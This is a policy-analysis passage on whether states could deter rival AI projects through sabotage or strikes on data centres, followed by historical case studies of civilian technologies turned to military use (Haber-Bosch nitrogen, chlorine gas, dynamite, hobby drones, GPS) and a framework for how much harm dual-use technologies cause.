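Sabotage over the network seems the most likely form of attack, because it is deniable and many AI companies are badly protected. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most laboratories "remarkably lax". But the damage may not last, because developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if it starts to go wrong. If sabotage went unnoticed for a week in a run like Beam's, which had 22 days of pretraining, the developer would lose that week plus the time needed to find the fault.

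An attack that destroyed chips would do more harm, but MIRI doubts that malicious software could reach all of a project's hardware. The machines may differ and belong to different operators, and an operator who noticed the attack could cut the power. In the war games MIRI's author has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects without stopping either, though he admits the sample is small.

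Finished models are even harder to destroy, because developers can keep copies on ordinary disks anywhere. Wildeford and Delaney think China could probably steal an American model, which would narrow the gap and reduce its reason to attack. A defender of MAIM, commenting under their essay, says theft is arguably a kind of sabotage, because it reduces the leader's advantage. A thief would still need enough chips to run the stolen model at scale.

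Better software also makes attacks on physical sites less effective. If a developer can reach the same result with a quarter of the chips, it can use a smaller site that is easier to hide, or keep working after losing most of a large one. Dispersal has a similar effect. If an attacker destroyed five of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's hypothetical scheme halfway through its 100-day run, the remaining 18 could in principle finish the other half in 64 days instead of 50. An enormous attack on American soil would then have delayed the run by two weeks, plus the time developers needed to restart.

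Hendrycks and Khoja answer that hardening a project would take a long time and put its owner at a disadvantage in the AI race. This is convincing for burying data centres, because their heat still has to escape, but less convincing for dispersing them, because Epoch AI found that the network linking the 23 sites would add under 1% to construction costs. The dispersed sites would still be visible from space, though.

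As a fallback, the same commenter suggests that states could agree to stay vulnerable by keeping their compute concentrated and their sites unhardened. A state could also threaten to attack any large underground site during construction. Under such an agreement, both governments would have to leave their most valuable industry exposed on purpose, even though data centres have already been struck.

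### Would the threat stop anyone, or make them strike first?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, that a state threatened with an attack on its AI project might as well continue, because it loses the project whether it gives in or is attacked. If a project would bring 100 points, costs 20, and has a 60% chance of being sabotaged, it is still worth 20 points on average, since 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20.

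MIRI concludes that MAIM would need to threaten more than the project itself. This would mean broader punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and a much higher risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is useful even against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on defence, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a significant concession, because the threat would then be slowing a race it had failed to prevent.

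Another danger is that each side attacks early. Arnold describes the reasoning that if the enemy thinks we are close to superintelligence, it will attack, so we must attack first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better security could make this worse. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only missiles would be left to back up threats against them, and every crisis would start near the highest level of escalation.

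The commenter under Wildeford and Delaney's essay gives the best reply to the fear of early attacks, which is that sabotaging a rival's project does not stop the rival from sabotaging yours. The attacker gains time only if its own data centres survive the response, so while both sides are vulnerable, a first strike is less useful than Arnold's reasoning suggests. This argument does not hold for a country with little AI of its own to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves name Russia as a state that might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models.

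### Osirak and Stuxnet

States have sabotaged dangerous technology before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. The two most instructive cases are an Israeli air raid on Iraq and the computer worm Stuxnet.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started up. Israel believed Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. In the test, q was very high because the target was one building above ground, and E was low because Iraq was already fighting Iran and could do little to Israel. The UN Security Council condemned the raid as a violation of the UN Charter, and the United States briefly held back a delivery of fighter jets.

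Iraq never rebuilt the reactor. It turned to enriching uranium instead, in secret and with many more staff. Israel had been able to see the reactor, but foreign intelligence services largely missed the new programme, which was still running when the Gulf War and UN inspectors ended it in 1991. Historians disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by several years or turned a half-hearted project into a serious one.

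The Stuxnet worm attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. The worm changed the speed of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, until some broke, while showing the operators normal readings. MIRI cites an estimate that it affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the broken machines and kept enriching uranium. Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years. Iran also built up its own cyber forces, and American officials blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks soon afterwards.

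An AI project might recover faster than either nuclear programme, because a developer can copy its models and code in minutes. Destroyed chips, like Iraq's reactor, would have to be replaced, so an attack would set back a country under export controls more than a country that can order new ones.

Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons. China had none either in 1963 and 1964, when American officials discussed attacking its nuclear sites. President Lyndon Johnson decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The United States chose not to attack China when it was poor and had no bomb, so it seems unlikely to attack now, when China has hundreds of warheads, over a data centre whose purpose is uncertain. The incentive to use cyberattacks is much stronger.

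In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to America's pre-emption of Iran's nuclear development, which they described as ongoing. Five months later the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. Whatever part the nuclear programme played in the decision to go to war, the comparison is poor evidence that sabotage is a stable alternative.

### Taiwan's chip factories

An attacker could also target chip production. TSMC makes most AI accelerators and still does its most advanced production mainly in Taiwan, in a few well-known factories that would be very hard to replace. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, and Hendrycks and colleagues treat the West's reliance on Taiwan's chips as a vulnerability.

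China would have more to gain than the United States from an attack on TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. American companies depend on TSMC for their best chips. Export controls already keep most of those chips from Chinese buyers, and China has its own factories for less advanced ones. China could also stop the shipments with a naval blockade, without bombing anything.

The effect on AI would be slow, because the factories supply future chips and the chips already in data centres would keep working. If a rival's compute would otherwise have doubled every ten months, as the power capacity of the largest AI site has, a complete halt in supply would leave it with half the expected compute after ten months and a quarter after twenty. That could matter a great deal in a long race, but it would not stop a project a few weeks from success, which is the emergency MAIM is meant to handle.

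If China attacked Taiwan, retaliation would do it enormous harm. The United States has long been deliberately vague about whether it would defend Taiwan, but MIRI, which uses the island as its example of deterrence, describes the implied threat as possible military intervention and severe economic consequences. China would also lose the many Taiwanese chips that go into its phones, cars and factory equipment. Damage to AI would be a side effect of a war over Taiwan and seems a weak reason to start one. The features that make chip factories tempting targets also make them easy to monitor, and MIRI suggests that chip factories and the concentration of compute would be better places for a red line than automated research.

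### What the strikes of 2026 change

Iran, Russia and Ukraine said they attacked data centres in retaliation or because the centres supported an enemy's military. None of them claimed to be stopping a rival from building superintelligence. Ukraine's raids on Yandex came closest to having that effect, since they shut down the machines that train Russia's leading language models. But Russia was far behind in AI, and nobody feared that Yandex would soon dominate the world.

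The strikes give some evidence about q. Cheap drones put several large sites out of action, even in countries with air defences, and three Yandex sites were knocked out within four days. But all these sites were within range of an enemy already at war, and a campus in the American Midwest or western China would be much harder to reach without ballistic missiles. The attacks give little evidence about E. Ukraine bombed the data centres of a nuclear power without provoking a nuclear response, but Russia was already bombing Ukraine, so each extra raid added little to the danger. A peacetime attack would start the war, so the attacker would have to weigh all the harm the war could bring.

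The attacks in the Gulf may have changed what governments consider normal. In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney wrote that the world saw missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. That taboo is weaker now, at least in wartime. After the attacks, the American security analyst Jacob Stokes proposed that, if China came close to AGI first, Washington should consider striking the data centres that train and run the system, even before it was finished. He acknowledged that this would be difficult, because the government would have to work out which sites to hit, which weapons to use, and how much it risked a wider war.

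### Changing the calculation

A government that wants to avoid such attacks can try to change each term of the test. It can lower q by becoming more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing defences against AI-enabled weapons, whoever develops AGI first. The government can raise E by declaring how it would respond to an attack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says the United States lacks a clear policy on attacks against its AI infrastructure and proposes committing to specific consequences, such as economic sanctions. Wildeford and Delaney mention promising massive retaliation, but call it risky.

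Reassurance lowers D, because a rival that does not expect to be dominated has less reason to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Reassurance is the hardest measure to achieve, since Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that Russia would not trust an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully.

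The proposals for resilience conflict with MAIM, which depends on both sides' projects staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily defended race would cause panic. The danger is greatest if defences stop cheap, deniable sabotage and leave missiles as the only option. Spare capacity carries less of that risk than secrecy or bunkers, because an attacker gains little from using any weapon against a developer that can restart elsewhere within weeks, and the developer need not hide anything.

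## How do civilian technologies come to be used for harm?

People used fertiliser works, industrial gas, mining explosives and toy aircraft as weapons, or to make them, long before anyone worried about AI accelerators. Sometimes they used a product exactly as sold or modified it. In other cases they took over the materials or factories behind it, learned to make it themselves, or relied on infrastructure that civilians were using at the same time. Most cases combine two or three of these routes.

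### A fertiliser factory goes to war

Crops and explosives both need nitrogen compounds. Before 1914 the main source was saltpetre, a nitrate mined in the Chilean desert. Makers of powder and explosives used only about a fifth of Chile's exports, according to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate* (2014).

The German chemist Fritz Haber found a way to make ammonia, a nitrogen compound, from nitrogen in the air, and Carl Bosch of the chemical company BASF scaled it up. BASF's plant at Oppau opened on 9 September 1913 and made 20 tonnes of ammonia a day for fertiliser. That year Germany consumed about 222,500 tonnes of nitrogen, more than half of it from Chile and less than 2% from Oppau. *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)* (Travis, 2015) describes how the plant was converted for the war effort.

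Germany had planned for a short war, and when its advance on Paris failed in September 1914, its army needed at least 12,000 tonnes of explosives a month. Bosch had to explain to senior officers how factories made explosives and why they depended on Chilean saltpetre. In October he guaranteed that an enlarged Oppau plant could supply the military, a pledge that Borchers, in *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process*, calls his "saltpetre promise". After the Royal Navy sank most of a German squadron off the Falkland Islands two months later, the British blockade cut Germany off from direct supplies from Chile.

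Explosives makers needed ammonia converted into concentrated nitric acid. A German plant had been doing this since 1908, but it relied on platinum, which came from Russia. BASF's chemists found a substitute for platinum, and the state put in six million marks. BASF began producing the acid in May 1915, twenty months after Oppau opened and about seven months after Bosch's promise.

The blockade had given Germany a strong reason to expand a process that was still a sideline. French aircraft first bombed Oppau on 27 May 1915, but its output still rose to about 250 tonnes of ammonia a day by early 1917. BASF built its next plant at Leuna, in central Germany, partly to get away from the bombers. By the end of the war, the two plants together made 650 tonnes a day.

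Oppau was only one source of the nitrogen that kept Germany in the war. In 1918 BASF made 140 tonnes of nitric acid a day, while its competitor Hoechst made 375. Hoechst bought some ammonia from Oppau but got much of the rest from cyanamide, a fertiliser that German companies already made before the war. The army therefore took over a whole industry, of which Haber and Bosch's process was the newest part. After the war the same plants could go back to making fertiliser.

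### Chlorine from the cylinder

Chlorine needed much less conversion. German companies already made it in bulk for industry and stored and shipped it as a liquid in steel cylinders. Haber, who was also helping the government obtain nitrates, proposed releasing it from those cylinders and letting the wind carry it to the enemy.

The army had first tried a sneezing powder, which failed, and tear gas, which worked so poorly in the cold at Bolimov, in Russian Poland, in January 1915 that most of the Russian soldiers did not notice it, according to EBSCO. The same account says Haber preferred cylinders because gas shells would be fragile and hard to make. Military History Online's *The Second Battle of Ypres*, a weaker source, adds that Germany was short of shells but had thousands of cylinders. Both reasons may have influenced the choice of cylinders.

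Some German commanders objected that gas would disgrace the country and that the Allies would copy it. An 1899 international declaration also barred Germany from firing projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. Defenders of the plan to release gas from cylinders replied that cylinders were not projectiles.

Special troops began burying the cylinders near the Belgian town of Ypres in February, working only at night and often less than 50 metres from the front line. According to Universität Stuttgart, they finished on 11 April and then waited eleven days for the right wind. On 22 April, at about five in the afternoon, they opened nearly 6,000 cylinders along seven kilometres of front. Estimates of the gas released range from 150 to 170 tonnes.

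The French troops opposite had no protection. ChemistryViews puts their losses at more than 1,100 dead and 7,000 injured, and Scientific American's *A War of Poison Gas, 1915* also gives over 1,000 dead. RFE/RL reports more than 6,000 dead, but that is so much higher than the other figures that it may include the injured. The attack opened a gap about five miles wide in the Allied line, according to the National WWI Museum and Memorial. The Germans could not exploit it because their commanders had not expected the gas to work so well and had few reserves ready.

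The Germans never got the same chance again. Within days Allied soldiers were breathing through wet cloth pads, and by 1916 the British had an effective gas mask. The objectors were also right that the enemy would copy the weapon. The British released chlorine at Loos on 25 September 1915, five months after Ypres. Both armies then moved on to more poisonous gases that had far fewer civilian uses.

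Chlorine was used as a weapon again a century later. In 2014, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concluded that it had been used in attacks on Syrian villages, and in 2016 a joint inquiry with the United Nations blamed Syrian government forces for some of those attacks. A treaty bans using chlorine as a weapon, but governments can't ban the substance because waterworks need it to disinfect drinking water.

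### Dynamite and the spread of know-how

Alfred Nobel, a Swedish chemist, patented dynamite in 1867. Nitroglycerine, a powerful liquid explosive, often went off by accident, and dynamite made it safe enough to carry. Miners and tunnel builders quickly adopted dynamite. Because it was safer to carry, it also became useful to people who wanted to bring a bomb into a city.

Russian revolutionaries were among the first to use dynamite for political attacks. In February 1880 Stepan Khalturin, who had taken a job as a carpenter in the Winter Palace, set off dynamite that he had smuggled in over several months. He killed eleven soldiers but missed the tsar. Technically trained members of his organisation, the People's Will, made their own explosives. Irish republicans, with money from supporters in the United States, bombed British barracks and railway stations between 1881 and 1885, and bombed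 the Tower of London and Parliament on a single day in January 1885.

French anarchists stole dynamite from a quarry in 1892 and used it to bomb the homes of judges and prosecutors in Paris. Johann Most, a German anarchist in the United States, took a job in an explosives factory to learn the trade and published a handbook on explosives in 1885. Once this knowledge was in print, a government could no longer control dynamite just by guarding mines and quarries.

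The Irish bombing campaign began about fourteen years after Nobel patented dynamite, though the technology was ready much earlier. The bombers had to add a way to set off the charge from a distance or after a delay, and they often got it wrong. An explosion at London Bridge in December 1884 killed only the three men planting the bomb.

The British government responded within weeks once the campaign reached London. In 1883 it set up a police unit for Irish cases, the forerunner of Special Branch. It also pushed a law through Parliament in about a day, making it a crime to possess explosives for an unlawful purpose. An Irish bomb-maker ran a secret workshop in Birmingham until a worker at his chemical supplier became suspicious and reported him to the police.

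### Hobby drones, from shop to front line

Armed groups were interested in small drones for decades before they had much success with them. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) lists earlier attempts by the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and the Colombian guerrilla group FARC. Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, was the first to use them on a large scale.

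The Islamic State first used commercial drones as they were sold. A quadcopter, a small aircraft with four rotors and a camera, could film propaganda, guide suicide drivers through the streets and show mortar crews where their shells fell. Documents that Iraqi forces found in Mosul show that in 2015 the group was recording each flight on a form that included a box to tick for bombing missions.

In October 2016 Kurdish soldiers brought down an Islamic State drone and took it back to their base, where a bomb hidden inside it killed two of them (Rassler, al-`Ubaydi and Mironova, *The Islamic State's Drone Documents*, 2017). Three months later the group released a video of quadcopters dropping small munitions on vehicles and people. A clever high-school pupil could have built the release mechanism. By the spring of 2017 Islamic State was carrying out 60 to more than 100 drone bombings a month,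 and on one day it had 70 drones in the air around Mosul.

Islamic State got its equipment from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, often through front companies. On 24 March 2015 one of its buyers ordered the same batch of drone parts twelve times from a single company, for more than $16,000 in all, for delivery to a Turkish town an hour's drive from territory the group held. Nothing suggests the seller reported the orders, although the pattern looks at least as odd as the purchases that gave away the Birmingham bomb-maker. The case shows how easily the group could buy drone parts, but American investigators think these early purchases were mostly for defence against American drones, so the parts may not have gone into the drones that dropped bombs over Mosul.

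The United States and its partners bombed Islamic State's drone workshops and pilot schools and sent jammers to the front. The Pentagon started a $700 million programme to find better defences, while Islamic State was spending thousands of dollars a month on its drones. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most consumer drones, programmed its products not to fly over large parts of Iraq and Syria. Rassler doubts that such limits are foolproof, since a skilled programmer could remove them and many of the group's drones were home-made. By September 2017 reported sightings had fallen to seven a month, but the group had also lost Mosul by then, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the defences.

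The bombings had killed more than a dozen people, by American military estimates, and wounded many more. Iraqi government forces copied the idea within months, and by October 2017 it had reached Mexico, where police caught four men with a drone that carried a bomb.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, both armies used unmodified DJI drones, mainly to find targets. In March, Ukraine's digital minister complained to DJI that its products were helping Russia kill civilians, which the company denied (Euronews, 2022). DJI suspended sales to both countries in late April (Gordon, 2022, *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia*). The drones kept arriving because volunteers and dealers bought them in other countries.

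From 2023, first-person-view (FPV) drones took over most of the killing. They are descended from the small racing drones that hobbyists fly through goggles, and they carry an explosive charge straight into the target. Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council says they appeared at the front because the army was short of artillery shells (*Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year*, 2026).

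| Date | Stage | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Islamic State's first known killing with a drone | Two dead |
| Spring 2017 | Peak of Islamic State's bombing | 60 to more than 100 attacks a month |
| 2023 | Russian production of FPV drones | About 15,000 a month |
| June 2026 | Russian production of FPV drones | More than 15,000 a day |
| June 2026 | Ukrainian strikes with drones of all kinds | 200,218 targets hit in the month |

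The Russian figures, which work out at about 5.5 million drones a year, come from a deputy prime minister quoted via Bloomberg in Világgazdaság's *Rémületes hírt közölt Oroszország* (2026). Ukraine's defence ministry thinks Russia plans to make more than 7 million in 2026, according to Portal Obronny's *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń. Rosja planuje wyprodukować 7 mln dronów* (2026). Estimates of Ukraine's own output vary just as much. Its security council claims capacity for more than 8 million FPV drones a year, but Charter 97's *Украина задействует на передовой в два раза больше FPV-дронов, чем Россия* (2026), which relays The Times, gives a planned total of 7 million drones, including about 4.5 million FPVs. Factories usually have more capacity than orders, so the lower FPV figure is probably closer to what the army will receive.

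The strike figures come from Ukraine's defence ministry, as reported in *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026). Even if the ministry's count is double the true number, Ukraine hit about a thousand times as many targets in June 2026 as Islamic State attacked in its worst month. Ukraine's security council attributes about 60% of Russian losses to FPV drones, and the Kyiv Independent attributes around 80% of all battlefield casualties to small drones. The two percentages measure different things, and the first comes from a warring party, but by either measure small drones are the deadliest weapon of the war.

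Defences against drones have never worked for long. Jamming works against radio-controlled drones, so manufacturers began making drones that trail a fibre-optic cable or use the onboard guidance described earlier. Both armies also use nets and interceptor drones. Ukraine's commander-in-chief told The Times that in good weather, reconnaissance drones quickly spot any group of troops within 40 km of the front. He said armoured vehicles are therefore destroyed before they reach the front, and soldiers on both sides have to advance on foot.

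Hobbyists supplied the basic design and cheap parts for FPV drones, and an arms industry grew out of them in about three years. More than 160 Ukrainian companies now make these drones, and in July 2026 Ukraine issued its first export licence for finished combat drones, to the US Army, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). *On the Horizon*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, predicts that the new methods will spread back to terrorist groups, because the war keeps lowering the cost and skill that a drone attack requires.

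### Satellite navigation, from the army and back

Satellite navigation began as a military technology. The US Defense Department approved the Global Positioning System (GPS) in 1973 and launched the first satellite in 1978. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and a receiver that picks up four of them can calculate its own position. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board, and President Ronald Reagan promised that civilians could use GPS for free once it was ready.

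The Pentagon worried that enemies would use GPS too, so it kept a precise, encrypted signal for itself and degraded the open one. A civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. The degradation first caused trouble for the Pentagon's own soldiers. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the army had too few military receivers and bought thousands of civilian ones, and the Pentagon switched off the degradation so that they would work properly. Eight years after Reagan promised civilians access to GPS, the army was using a civilian product as sold, though the product depended on the military's own satellites.

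President Bill Clinton permanently ended the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals in May 2000, and accuracy improved roughly tenfold overnight. Cheap receivers went into cars, phones and eventually hobby drones, which use them to hover in one place and fly back to their launch point. Islamic State used quadcopters with such receivers in war, and Ukrainian investigators have found commercial navigation parts in the long-range Shahed drones that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities.

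An attacker can use satellite navigation without buying, stealing or altering anything that belongs to the operator. The signal reaches everyone, and the United States cannot shut out one drone while serving the cars around it. Switching off GPS over a region would no longer help much, because most receivers can also use the Russian, Chinese and European systems. Armies therefore jam the signals near the front or broadcast false ones, which also disrupts civilian aircraft and ships hundreds of kilometres away. Cloud providers also have trouble excluding attackers, but less so, because they can close accounts.

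### What recurs

In most of these cases the user was short of something, and the civilian product was usually a substitute, often a worse one at first. The Irish bombers had no army and Islamic State had no air force. States had shortages too. Germany lacked saltpetre and probably gas shells in the winter of 1914, the American army lacked GPS receivers in 1990, and Ukraine lacked artillery shells in 2023.

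Once someone decided to turn a civilian technology into a weapon, adapting it took months. Dynamite had been on sale for more than a decade before revolutionaries began using it. German companies had sold liquid chlorine for about 25 years before the gas attack at Ypres, which Haber's troops prepared in about three months. BASF needed about seven months to deliver nitric acid. The long delays came before the decision, so a technology's age is a poor guide to how quickly someone could misuse it.

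The physical additions were mostly small, such as a release mechanism for a quadcopter, but organisation was harder. Islamic State had factories, training and quality checks that earlier groups lacked, and the German army had to train special troops to handle gas. Nitrogen is the exception, because BASF had to solve a difficult chemical problem and build enormous plants that only a state could pay for.

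Opponents nearly always copied the idea if they could. Britain used gas five months after the gas attack at Ypres, and Iraqi forces dropped bombs from quadcopters within months of facing them. Defences also followed quickly, but some lasted longer than others. Gas masks made chlorine much less useful within about a year, while drone designers are still finding ways round each new jammer after four years of war.

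Manufacturers and sellers differed in how much influence they had over the harmful use of their products. BASF worked with the army and took its money. DJI said it abhorred the military use of its drones and could change their software remotely, yet it could not keep them out of Ukraine. A seller's suspicion stopped one bomb-maker in Birmingham, but online shops sent parts to the edge of a war zone without a similar check.

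The amount of harm varied far more than the method. The Irish and Islamic State bombings described here killed a few dozen people in total, while the factories at Oppau and Leuna supplied a war that killed millions. All five technologies stayed in civilian use, usually with more rules than before. People used all five for harm, so these cases cannot show how often a useful technology is never used that way.

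## What determines how far a dual-use technology is exploited?

Scholars have partly explained why some civilian technologies do far more harm than others. Some ask why armed groups choose certain weapons or which states can adopt a new one. Others ask which technologies governments manage to limit by treaty, or who gains when attackers and defenders both spend more. None of them puts it this way, but their answers fit into a simple chain:

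harm = actors with a motive × share of them with access × share of those able to use it × damage per use after defences

### Why one small factor matters

Each row of the table multiplies four invented numbers, assuming that everyone who is able to attack does so once a year.

| Invented technology | Actors with a motive | Share with access | Share of those able to use it | Deaths per use | Expected deaths a year |
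|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap flying bomb | 1,000 | 50% | 40% | 2 | 400 |
| The same bomb, when jammers stop nine in ten | 1,000 | 50% | 40% | 0.2 | 40 |
| Germ weapon | 100 | 50% | 0.2% | 300 | 30 |
| The same germ weapon, once it is ten times easier to make | 100 | 50% | 2% | 300 | 300 |
| Nuclear bomb | 100 | 0.01% | 50% | 100,000 | 500 |

One attack with the germ weapon kills 150 times as many people as one flying bomb, but the germ weapon causes less than a tenth as many deaths per year as flying bombs do. Only one in 500 people who can get the ingredients can make a weapon from them, so there is only about one attack every ten years. Skill could also increase more than any other factor. The share of people who have it could in theory rise 500-fold, while access to the germs could at most double.

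The nuclear bomb would be used about once in 200 years, so most people would never see an attack, but its average toll is higher than the flying bomb's. A tiny factor makes attacks rare, but the expected harm can still be large if the damage is enormous.

Access to a technology and the skill to use it usually go together, because the money that buys equipment also pays engineers. Treating them as unrelated therefore underestimates the number of capable actors. Suppose 1% of 1,000 actors can get a technology and 1% have the skill to use it. Multiplying the two shares gives 0.1 capable actors, but if the same ten rich states have both, there are ten. The third factor therefore counts only people who already have access.

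The chain also leaves out repeated use. Only two armies are fighting with drones in Ukraine, and the harm grew mainly because they used far more drones. For a war like that, the formula needs a fifth factor, the number of uses per actor.

### Who can get it and use it?

Audrey Kurth Cronin, who studies terrorism, asked why armed groups choose the technologies they do. She explains in *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* that she could learn little about the future from the record of al-Qaeda and similar groups, so she collected data on earlier periods for her book *Power to the People*. According to Small Wars Journal, she distinguishes closed technological revolutions, in which social, political or economic forces restrict access to the technology, from open ones, in which the public can easily get it. Nuclear weapons came from a closed revolution and dynamite from an open one.

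According to Air University Press' review, *Power to the People* argues that violent groups are drawn to technologies that are accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry, easy to hide and no longer cutting-edge. Low cost and availability widen access, simplicity lets a larger share of people use the technology, and a small, concealable weapon is more likely to get past guards. Older technologies also tend to be cheaper and more reliable than new ones. The book's conclusion, as quoted in an American Physical Society review, has a slightly different list that adds "effective" and "multiuse". "Effective" explains little, because a weapon that groups keep using to kill people is effective almost by definition.

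Cronin's best evidence that access matters concerns dynamite. War on the Rocks reports that the vast majority of the 1,291 bombings in her data happened within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This fits her account, but two facts weaken it as evidence. A circle with that radius covers about 70,000 square miles, more than England and Wales together, and explosives factories tended to be in industrial regions, which had more people, more targets and more newspapers to report an attack.

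Cronin's other main case is the Kalashnikov rifle (AK-47), which was designed for soldiers with no previous training. It was shorter and lighter than comparable rifles, and its interchangeable parts were made by machine. The rifle shows how simplicity helps a weapon spread, but it was never a civilian product. In the Air University Press review, Matthew Ormsbee objects that dynamite and the rifle were both inherently lethal, so comparing them with social media, 3D printers and civilian drones is a leap. The war in Ukraine has since proved Cronin right about drones. Ormsbee's objection still has force for social media, which can be used to recruit attackers but is not itself lethal.

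Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that adopting a military innovation takes money to buy or build it and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations. He calls these requirements financial intensity and organisational capital. He tests this on aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons, battle fleets and suicide terrorism. A carrier is extremely expensive, and a navy also has to learn a new way of fighting around it. Suicide bombing costs very little, but a group has to find people willing to die and persuade its supporters to accept the method.

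Civilian demand can remove much of the financial barrier to military use. Political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, citing Horowitz, note that technologies developed commercially tend to be cheaper than those developed by militaries, because competition drives down development costs. This helps explain why armies could afford millions of drones.

Organisational capital is harder to measure than money. Horowitz uses a terrorist group's age, on the assumption that older groups resist change more. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for scholars, think size is a better measure. A 25-year-old group of 30 people would count as rigid by its age but flexible by its size, so whether a case supports the theory could depend on the measure used.

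Some skills also cannot be written down, and people learn them by working with someone who already has them. Instructions can describe each step of a process without teaching the reader how to notice when one is going wrong. Islamic State, for example, ran schools for its drone pilots, although anyone can read a drone's manual. Such skills can be lost if an experienced team breaks up, even if its documents survive.

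### Can governments agree to limit it?

A treaty can reduce access to a technology in many countries at once, but only if governments can check that the others are complying. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the prospects for such treaties by two properties of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it, which depends partly on its cost.

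If military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors need a closer look. If the technology is everywhere, a closer look also exposes military and commercial secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. Combining the two properties gives four situations:

| | Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles since 1970 | Possible with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear technology |
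| **Many uses** | Possible with limited or no inspections, as with warships and aircraft | A "dead zone", as with cyber weapons, and drones since 2006 |

Soviet missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile programme, so the Americans demanded inspections of both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known sites. American intelligence could now distinguish the two, and the governments agreed to limit missiles without inspections.

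Anti-satellite weapons proved hard to ban because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on them failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find an acceptable way to prove that it was harmless.

Vaynman and Volpe divide the history of 24 technologies into 29 periods. They judge that 23 periods strongly support their theory, one moderately supports it, and five are neutral. The lack of contrary cases deserves some caution, because they coded the periods themselves and already knew the outcomes. The rocket and satellite cases are more convincing because they draw on what officials wrote at the time.

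The theory explains treaties, which are only one influence on harm. States have reached agreements on both conventional explosives and modern firearms, and both have killed enormous numbers of people. Limits on armies' stocks would not have stopped French anarchists from stealing dynamite from a quarry.

### What gets past the defences?

The last factor in the chain depends on the offence-defence balance. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines this for invasions as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a $1 million defence, the ratio is 3:1.

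Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that the balance between offense and defense may change as both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half a border is almost useless because attackers can go around it. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but is far more than twice as effective.

They apply the same reasoning to software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds some of them at random. The attacker can use the flaws it has found, minus those the defender has also found and repaired:

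usable flaws = flaws the attacker finds × (100 − flaws the defender finds) ÷ 100

If a system has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 10 at random, the attacker can use, on average, the 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker can use 25, and if each finds 90, it can use 9 again. More spending by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, but later helps the defender, who finds almost all the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

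Missile defence probably never reaches the second stage. Suppose an attacker fires 10 missiles at a ship, and the defender fires two interceptors at each, with a 50% chance of success per interceptor. A quarter of the missiles, two or three, get through. If the attacker doubles its missiles and the defender doubles its interceptors, a quarter still get through, but that is now five missiles. The defender cannot saturate the air with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain, but they think defensive drones might one day saturate the air around a target, since drones can hover and coordinate.

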